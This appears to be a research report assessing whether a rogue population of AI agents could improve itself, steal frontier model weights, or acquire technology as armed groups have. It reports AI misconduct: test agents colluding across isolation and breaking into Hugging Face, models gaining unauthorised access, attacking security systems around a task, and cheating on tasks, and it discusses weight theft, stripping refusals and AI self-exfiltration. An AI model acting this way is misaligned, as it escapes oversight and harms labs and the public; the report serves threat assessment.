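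The loop accelerates if the result is above 1. The return to research measures how much methods eventually improve when research effort rises. The estimate is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows 2.7-fold, and it comes from the same estimate as the 4.5 points per doubling. The result exceeds 1 only if each additional ECI point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

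The middle number is the hardest to measure. In a survey reported in the documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. The formula uses the logarithm of the gain, which is about 0.087 per point, so the result is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

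At 0.56, the loop magnifies improvements, but each further gain is smaller than the last. A 1% gain in efficiency would lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%.

The result is sensitive to both uncertain inputs. The next table shows it for productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, the range from a METR survey of technical workers, and for efficiency growth of tenfold a year, the highest estimate. Growth in research inputs stays at threefold.

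| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the two highest figures combined pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a gain on engineers' tasks usually means a smaller gain in research as a whole. But they also think the effect of each additional point has been growing, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. It is therefore plausible that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but that could soon change.

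An acceleration might also be short. Suppose two parts of training use equal amounts of compute, and agents can reduce only one of them. Even eliminating that part would only double training efficiency. Similarly, software that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double its performance. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts and expect agents to help most where results are easy to check.

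### Automated research on small budgets

Small experiments give some idea of what a population could attempt. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program in which an agent edits the training code of a language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model's error falls. He left agents working on his own training code for about two days, and they tried around 700 changes, of which about 20 helped. Those 20 also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the time to train a model of GPT-2's quality by 11%.

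GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about frontier training. It does show that agents can improve code that an expert has already tuned, on a budget that a rogue population could afford. The best available evidence suggests that they could not keep finding 11% savings every two days, a pace that would triple the code's efficiency in less than three weeks.

METR measured how agents' results improved with spending on a similar task, which was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent found its first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where it levelled off isn't very reliable. But the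 curve is consistent with the idea that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. A thousand copies of one model would probably find the same ones.

Optimising a program is also much easier to score than open-ended research, which includes deciding what to test and what the results mean. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of open-ended research by AI. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that expert reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both research judgement and execution. Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that promising ideas alone would not be enough. A rogue population would have no experts to catch its mistakes unless it hired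 them.

AI models' research judgement may be improving. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude's choices at decision points in real research with those of its own staff. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. However, Mythos Preview is a closed model, and picking the next step in a project that people have already set up is easier than choosing the project.

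Chen and colleagues surveyed published work on self-improvement and found that almost all of it tests systems against a fixed measure that someone else supplies. They divide the choice of research direction into checking whether an idea works and deciding which ideas are worth checking. Better tests help only with the first. They also describe "scientific amnesia", in which a system gets better results from one research campaign to the next without accumulating knowledge of how to do research. A population could keep records of every experiment and still have this problem if its agents recorded which changes worked but not why.

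### What it would take outside a laboratory

The loop would close in a rogue population only if an improved model raised the agents' research output enough to pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, on hardware the population controlled. The agents would need either improvements that work in small training runs or small experiments that reliably predict what will work in large ones. In the second case, they would also need enough chips for the large run. They would have to judge their own results accurately over many rounds, but agents tested on simpler post-training tasks have often chosen poor methods and sometimes cheated.

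Even if all this held, the population would not necessarily catch up. The threshold determines whether progress accelerates, not its initial speed. A laboratory could use the same methods with a thousand times the hardware and better models, so its loop would probably close earlier and run faster. Agents could gain ground if they found something that laboratories missed and kept it secret, but they could not count on making such a discovery.

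A long pause at the frontier would change the calculation most. Suppose the laboratories stopped training stronger models and the population had the best open-weight model, 8 ECI points behind. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, it would need 3.4 times as much effective compute to close that gap. If the open model had taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the agents would have to add the equivalent of 1.2 × 10²⁶. A budget of $6 million a year would rent about 250 H100s, which could perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. If further training of the open model were as efficient as training a new one, closing the gap would take:

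- with no improvement in methods: about 50 years
- with 3.5% better methods each year from the population's own research: about 30 years
- with methods three times better each year, because others kept publishing: a little over four years

These figures leave out forgetting, failed runs and any gains from cheaper post-training, and they hold only if the population survives and keeps its income throughout. On these figures, Segerie and Ngo each seem to have been partly right. A pause would give the agents time to catch up, but at this budget they would need other people's research to do so within a few years. Governments that wanted to prevent the agents from catching up would have to consider the publication of new training methods as well as access to chips.

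## Could it steal a frontier model's weights?

Agents that stole a frontier model's weights would reach the frontier at once, without any training or research of their own. They would still need machines that could run the model. The weights are also among the laboratories' most closely guarded files.

### What a stolen model would be worth

A stolen model does not improve, so the population would match the frontier only until a laboratory released a better model. Epoch AI's main estimate puts open models four months behind closed ones, so a theft would save the agents about four months of waiting for an open model of the same quality. The table shows how their advantage over the best open model would shrink, in ECI points, if that model and the frontier both gained 15 points a year, with the frontier 8 points ahead.

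| Months after the theft | Behind the frontier | Ahead of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 15 | −7 |

Open models would catch up with the stolen model after a little more than six months, in line with Epoch's stricter estimate of the lag. After that, the agents would do better to download an open model. To stay within 5 points of the frontier, they would have to steal a new model every four months, and each theft a laboratory discovered would give it a reason to tighten security.

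Stealing a model's weights could be more valuable if its developer restricts access to some of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a group of testers will at first have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI enforces such limits partly by training the model to refuse requests and partly by screening requests with separate programs. The screening programs are not part of the weights, so a thief would not have to get past them, and further training can remove the refusals. Agents with Astra's weights could therefore use abilities that ordinary customers can't.

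Laboratories also have unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic uses heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. It did noticeably better than earlier models on many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Stealing such a model could put the agents slightly ahead of any model on the market.

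The agents could also use a stolen model to train smaller ones, with no provider to hide its reasoning or close their account. The smaller models might keep some of its capabilities and run on hardware that couldn't run the original.

### What the agents would need to run it

The American research organisation RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) what a thief would need besides the weights. The main requirement is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which is how its layers are arranged and connected. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it contains much less information and more employees have to know it.

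The leading laboratories rarely publish the size of their models. If a frontier model had 3 trillion parameters, about as many as the largest open ones, its weights would take up 6,000 GB at 16 bits each. Even compressed to 4 bits, they would need three servers with eight H100s each, which together would cost about $1,600 a day to rent.

A population with a steady income might manage this, but one that ran on household devices could not. The file's size also helps the laboratory, because large transfers are easier to notice or prevent. If the laboratory limited outgoing data to 10 million bits per second, copying 6,000 GB would take almost eight weeks.

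### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five levels of security, each strong enough to stop a particular class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
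| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND based the levels on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts. It identified 38 attack methods and judged that eight were probably feasible only for state agencies. The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed more about what states could do. They also agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

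A rogue population would not match any single level on this scale. One with 1,000 agents and $6 million a year would have as many members as a level 5 operation, but a budget between levels 3 and 4. It would have no staff who could enter a building, and none of the equipment and secret knowledge that states build up over years. For most purposes it would probably resemble a criminal syndicate with an unusually large workforce.

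RAND's ratings also date from 2024, when AI could do little of this work. Nevo, RAND's lead author, has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that attackers with few resources will get more and more help from AI models. If so, a laboratory would need stronger defences each year to stay at the same security level.

### What the laboratories say about their defences

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against misuse and weight theft that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Under the company's August 2026 risk report, the measures against theft are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the document. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously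 unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers.

On RAND's scale, this puts Anthropic at roughly level 3 against outsiders and below level 3 against insiders. The company lists ten controls, including a limit on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The public version of the report leaves out the caveats on six of them, so outside readers can't judge how well the controls work in practice.

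In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them, but that it cannot guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to have substantially strengthened its internal systems by July 2027.

Anthropic has also built prototypes of its main systems that are isolated from outside networks. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some inference in isolated environments in the near future, though the prototypes had not focused on the physical security to match. Full isolation is difficult for a company that sells its models, because customers need to reach them online.

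OpenAI has described its measures but has not said which class of thief they are meant to stop. In August, it announced stronger weight protection and encryption for its most capable models in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends RAND security levels for models with particular abilities, including level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations do not show how well Google protects its weights now.

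Anthropic has also turned RAND's level 4 from its own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and GovAI notes that the company did not weaken any existing protection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if safety requires level 4 across the industry, anything less at Anthropic must be insufficient. His objection is logically sound, but it does not show that a single company could reach level 4 without falling behind its competitors.

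Level 5 is further off. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a paraphrase of Anthropic's announcement, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. Researchers published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for this level, in 2026.

A rogue population would usually be much weaker than such a state, so a laboratory's lack of level 5 security does not mean that the population could steal its weights. But Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds data centres run by different providers, some with weaker security than others. It also expects people who want to misuse a model to have more reason to steal it as identity checks and measures against distillation make lawful access less useful to them. Rogue agents would have the same motive, since identity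 checks would often exclude them.

Thieves might instead take a laboratory's training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods are harder to contain than a file of weights, because people can pass some of them on in a short conversation. Stolen methods would help a rogue population much more slowly than stolen weights, because the population would still need the computing power to train a model with them.

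### What agents have done on test networks

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network gives some idea of how close agents are to the necessary skill. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The later Mythos version also completed an attack on a second simulated network, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts.

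Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with one from 26% to 88%. These models can clearly complete the whole attack sometimes, but the later version may not be twice as good as the earlier one.

A rogue population would more likely run an open-weight model. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model on these tests, kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It was unclear whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

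In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that it was no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Later test results are less clear-cut. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest parts of a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Leading American models averaged about 76% on it.

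AISI's networks lack several obstacles that an intruder would face at a frontier laboratory. The agents start with access to the network, which an intruder would first have to gain. The designers made sure that a complete path to the goal existed, whereas a well-run laboratory tries to leave none. The networks are small and have no security staff or tools for stopping an intruder. Agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so they can make many detectable mistakes and still succeed.

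That freedom matters a great deal in a long attack. Suppose each of 32 steps has a fixed chance of going unnoticed, and the defenders stop the attack as soon as they notice anything. The chance of finishing unnoticed is then:

- at 99% per step: 0.99³² = 72%
- at 95% per step: 0.95³² = 19%
- at 90% per step: 0.90³² = 3%

AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. The tests may also understate what agents can do, because performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

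OpenAI has since reported stronger results for Astra. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The tests covered individual pieces of software, so they do not show that Astra could break into a whole organisation with staff watching for intruders. Astra's weights are also closed, so a rogue population would have to steal them before it could run Astra independently to help steal another model's weights.

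### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal its answer keys.

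The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026), and later paused training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching a catastrophically dangerous level of ability, but he also discusses an article that rejects the word "rogue" for it. These agents were not a rogue population, because they ran on a developer's systems and the developer could shut them down.

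The incident shows that agents can get into a real company without a person directing the attack. It is weaker evidence that a rogue population could steal from a frontier laboratory. Most of the models on Hugging Face are already free to download, so an intruder there would find few that could raise its own capability, and the attackers were frontier agents with far more computing power than a rogue population could expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports three cases in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake in another company's test environment gave them internet access.

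### Whether the defenders would keep their advantage

A laboratory would defend its weights with better models than a rogue population could run. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the laboratory's model can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the agents' model can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, so the difference may now be larger. The laboratory can also use a new model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before anyone outside has access to that model, and the laboratory controls the network and its records.

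The usual reply is that an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. RAND makes the same point about repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because a laboratory that noticed one would fix the weakness and watch for similar attempts. Having several targets to choose from might help the agents more. If five laboratories had comparable models and each had an independent 2% chance of losing its weights in a year, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would lose them.

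People and suppliers may also be weaker points than the laboratory's network. A better defensive model would not stop an authorised employee from helping the agents, or make every supplier careful. The Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, and an outside testing environment caused the three Claude incidents. Agents without a legal identity might struggle to win an employee's trust, but they could offer money, and some of the people they approached might not realise who was paying.

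An insider could also be an AI model. Frontier agents already write code and run experiments inside the laboratories, so they are much closer to the weights than any outside group. If one of them copied its own weights and escaped, the resulting population would start with frontier capabilities. Anthropic plans to have AI examine records of all its important development work for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

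OpenAI has tested whether its models would attack the security systems around a task when the task itself was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The difference is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of test run by the developer.

After a theft, the laboratory would still have its own copy of the weights. It could study how agents running that model behave, look for reliable weaknesses and share what it learned with cloud providers. The laboratory and the police would also have a much stronger reason to pursue the population than if the agents had downloaded an open model.

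For agents outside the laboratory, waiting looks better than stealing as long as developers keep publishing strong open models. A stolen model would be useful for six months, during which it would average about 4 ECI points above the best open one. With an assumed 5% chance of success, the expected gain is only 0.2 points, and a failed attempt could expose the whole population. If open releases stopped, the agents would be 23 points behind the frontier after a year, and a successful theft would close the entire gap.

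## What does the record of non-state groups seeking advanced technology show?

No known rogue AI population has tried any of these routes, but cults, armed groups and drug gangs have often sought technology that governments wanted to keep from them. Some had far more money than a rogue population could expect. Their record gives a rough base rate for how often such attempts succeed, before accounting for how AI differs.

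### Getting a technology and being able to use it

Jackson (2001), in *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups*, started from research on how companies adopt new technology. His framework covers both a group's decision to seek a technology and the obstacles to using it afterwards. The outcome depends on the technology and its source, and on the group's leaders, money, skills, surroundings and age. A group can therefore buy a machine and still fail because no member can run it.

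RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, and most projects need both. Explicit knowledge exists in a physical form, such as a manual, a blueprint or a device, and is easy to pass on. Tacit knowledge is the skill and intuition that people build through practice. It is hard to put into words, so a learner often has to learn from an expert in person.

Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but it still sent people to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, to learn how to carry out large attacks. Such exchanges also happen between groups with little in common. A RAND study reported by EHS Today found groups from the Middle East, Colombia, Indonesia and the United Kingdom trading technologies.

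RAND also divides a group's learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the right members, and storing it so that it survives the loss of any one person. A group that fails at any of the four may not learn at all.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, is the best-documented case of a rich group attempting difficult science. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. ICT's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo* cites estimates of its assets from $300 million to $1 billion. Even the lower figure is 50 times the $6 million that 1,000 working agents might earn in a year, on an optimistic estimate.

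The cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and spent millions of dollars on biological and chemical weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) studied this work with help from former insiders. The cult attempted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. It had more success with chemical weapons. Its two sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

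Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference partly to tacit knowledge. He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria.

Secrecy made Aum Shinrikyo's biological work harder. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult avoided legitimate collections of biological samples, presumably because police could have traced an order. He thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain. Its leaders also hindered the work by exaggerating the progress of their own projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara.

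The police did little to stop any of this (CNAS describes their pursuit as "remarkably lax"), but even occasional police action caused long delays. In autumn 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing the cult was building a chemical plant on the land. The cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

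Once the police did pursue the cult, they made arrests quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), officers had more than 300 members in custody by early May 1995, less than two months after the Tokyo subway attack, and they caught Asahara on 16 May.

### Drug traffickers' radios and boats

Drug traffickers have mostly used technology that others developed. From about 2006, the Mexican cartel Los Zetas built a private radio network across several states from commercial antennas, signal repeaters and handheld radios. The cartel hired some of the specialists it needed and apparently coerced others. The Mexican news site Animal Político counted 36 engineers and technicians who had disappeared or been kidnapped over about four years, with no ransom demands.

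In late 2011 the Mexican army said it had seized 167 antennas and more than 1,400 radios in four northern states. Cartels could easily replace such equipment because it was sold openly, and the authorities kept finding new antennas in later years.

Colombian traffickers developed boats that travel with most of the hull under water, which makes them hard to see. Small crews build them from fibreglass and ordinary marine engines at hidden sites in coastal forests. US officials have estimated the cost at $1 million to $2 million each. A six-tonne cargo of cocaine is worth about $150 million at a wholesale price of about $25,000 a kilogram, so traffickers can sink the boat after one trip and still make a large profit. In July 2025 Colombia's navy seized an uncrewed version with a Starlink satellite antenna.

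True submarines, which can travel fully submerged, have been much harder for traffickers to build. In 2000 Colombian police found a half-built one in a warehouse near Bogotá, with signs that Russian engineers had helped. In 2010 police in Ecuador seized a finished one before its first voyage. Each took more work and time to build than the simpler boats, and losing it cost the owners more. Some submarines may have sailed undetected.

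### Groups with a state behind them

Hezbollah got its advanced weapons mainly from Iran, which helped found the group in the early 1980s. In 2018 the US government estimated Iran's support at about $700 million a year. Iran supplied trainers as well as weapons, so Hezbollah received tacit knowledge along with the equipment. Hezbollah also learned from its own experience. According to RAND, it set up expert units for particular tasks, and these units improved faster than the temporary teams it had used before.

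The Houthis in Yemen followed a similar path after they took the capital in 2014. They captured much of the national army's equipment, and UN investigators repeatedly traced parts of their newer missiles and drones to Iran. They attacked more than 100 merchant ships in just over a year, starting in November 2023.

Such groups depend on their supply lines. When the Syrian government fell in December 2024, Hezbollah lost the land route through which it had received most of its Iranian weapons.

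A group gains much less from a state's protection if the state doesn't also supply technology. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (Daly, Parachini and Rosenau, 2005) examined attempts to obtain nuclear materials and concluded that neither large resources nor sanctuary in a state guaranteed success, and that even sophisticated groups had fallen for scams.

### Islamic State's drones

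Islamic State, which captured large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, built a fleet of attack drones from hobby drones and parts that were sold openly. Don Rassler, of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found that the group had bought components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. By early 2017 the group was carrying out 60 to 100 or more drone attacks a month.

The group didn't need to do its own aircraft research, because demand from hobbyists had already made small drones cheap and easy to fly. Its advantage was temporary. Opponents began jamming and shooting down the drones, and attacks became much rarer after the group lost the cities where it had workshops and trained operators.

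### What worked and what failed

The table compares these cases with the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which developed its own weapon. Figures for money and staff are rough because none of these groups published accounts.

| Group and technology | Money | People | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological weapons | millions of dollars | a few trained scientists | about four years, with a long break | every attack failed |
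| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical weapons | millions of dollars | trained chemists and many helpers | about five years, with a break | two deadly attacks, then the cult's collapse |
| Los Zetas, radio network | drug income | hired and kidnapped technicians | at least five years | worked across several states |
| Colombian traffickers, low-profile boats | $1 million to $2 million a boat | small building crews | since the 1990s | now routine |
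| Hezbollah, missiles and rockets | about $700 million a year from Iran for all purposes | tens of thousands of fighters, Iranian trainers | since the 1980s | over 100,000 rockets by 2023 |
| Islamic State, drones | a few thousand dollars a drone | small units and foreign buyers | about three years | dozens of attacks a month at its peak |
| Provisional IRA, mortars | a few million pounds a year for all purposes | several hundred active members | about 20 years | reliable enough for major attacks |

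Groups generally did well when someone else had already solved the hardest technical problems and they could buy the result or get it from a sponsor. They did badly at original development and at projects that needed a large hidden site for months. They succeeded by finding technology that was good enough for a particular job, and none caught up in overall technology with the armed forces or police opposing them.

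### Cases that do not fit

The IRA is the clearest exception. RAND reports that it could have looked for mortars on the international arms market but chose to build its own, even as one of the world's most experienced armies hunted its members. The early mortars were inaccurate and killed civilians and some of the people using them. The group's engineers studied the failures and changed the designs. By 1991 the mortars were good enough for the group to attack 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's residence.

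Aum's chemical attacks are a partial exception. The cult made the agent itself, but the chemistry was decades old and the equipment was sold openly. Its biological programme doesn't fit the pattern perfectly either, because it failed even though the police hardly pursued it. The IRA succeeded despite intense pursuit, so pursuit alone can't explain the outcomes.

The quality of feedback may explain more. The IRA's engineers could see the result of each attempt and correct one fault after another. Aum's biologists had to get a long series of steps right, and when nobody fell ill they could not tell which step had failed. Bleek notes that the exact causes of the failure are still unclear. Rogue agents would have the same difficulty judging whether a new training method had improved a model's general ability.

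Persistence also matters. Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum's trial and error took time and exposed the group to disruption, but that it still found a way to cause mass casualties. According to Fox News' *Study*, Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, because a group can fail many times and then succeed. An AI population's early failures would therefore be weak evidence that it would keep failing.

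### Few cases, and not a random sample

Six groups are far too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If half of all such attempts succeeded, four independent attempts would still have about a 6% chance of all failing. These groups were also not independent, since several learned from one another or had the same sponsor.

The choice of cases probably also makes success look more common than it is. RAND deliberately chose groups with a reputation for innovation, and it counts only changes that benefit a group as learning. Groups that never got far leave little trace in the literature. One that RAND mentions is Bolivia's Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army, which had about 100 members and could not continue after its leaders were captured.

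Secrecy could bias the record the other way, because a group that acquired a technology without attracting attention would be missing from it. Investigators know about Aum's laboratories because the cult collapsed and its members talked. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that no American agency had considered Aum dangerous before the subway attack, although the cult had been buying equipment around the world.

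### Where AI agents would have it easier

AI agents would find two of RAND's four learning processes, distributing and storing knowledge, much easier than people do. A human expert may need years to train a successor, and an arrest can remove the only person who knows how something works. Agents can share a skill by making exact copies of a file. RAND suggests that governments could target a group's "learning leadership", the people it depends on to learn. Removing one agent from a population of identical agents would remove no knowledge.

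Agents may also start with knowledge that is tacit for people. Programmers leave traces of their know-how in bug reports, forum discussions and successive versions of their code, and a model trained on these may have picked up skills that no single text explains. Training on thousands of programming tasks gives it something like practice. Some of the practical knowledge behind large training runs is also public. In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training a model with 175 billion parameters.

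But laboratories have never published much of what they know about training at the frontier. The agents' poor choice of methods in post-training tests also suggests that they have more technical skill than judgement. They may also be worse than a human group at interpreting what they learn. RAND notes that groups benefit when members with different views examine the same information, and agents that all run on one model would have less varied views.

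Software experiments are also far cheaper and safer than work on weapons. Early in the IRA's campaign, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. An agent that ruins an adapter loses only a few dollars of computing, and it needs no materials beyond the machines it already has. The history of armed groups is therefore a poor guide to how agents would fare with scaffolds, fine-tuning and merging, and it probably understates their chances.

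Open-weight models give the agents some of what Iran gave Hezbollah, namely finished technology they could not have developed themselves. The models' developers do not choose to help the agents, so they have no influence over them. A government that secretly supplied chips would have influence, because it could threaten to take the chips away. The population might then no longer be free of human control.

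### Where the comparison holds

Large training runs have more in common with Aum's factories. They need a site with a great deal of power, suppliers who are willing to sell, and weeks or months without serious interruption. Suppose something forces a population to leave its machines at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance of getting through a job without interruption is e^(−job length ÷ 30 days):

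- one day of fine-tuning: 97%
- one week of reinforcement learning: 79%
- 60 days of pretraining: 14%

If interruptions came only once a year on average, the chance of completing the 60-day run without one would rise to 85%. A stable location therefore matters far more for pretraining than for smaller jobs. Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State all controlled territory while they developed their technology. The closest equivalent for agents would be a data-centre owner who ignored complaints, and few such owners are likely to have thousands of AI chips.

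An interruption would usually set agents back less than it did Aum, which dismantled its buildings and lost more than a year. The agents could resume from a saved copy of the model, but they would first need to find another cluster. Sellers could be an obstacle, as they were for Aum. The Senate staff found that some American companies became suspicious and did not complete their sales to Aum, although others asked no questions.

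Buying from strangers also carries a risk of sabotage. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded within minutes of each other. Israeli intelligence had secretly supplied them with explosives inside, and they had worked normally until then. Defenders could similarly publish a model or training data with a hidden fault that benchmark scores would not reveal. If every agent used the same download, one fault could affect the whole population.
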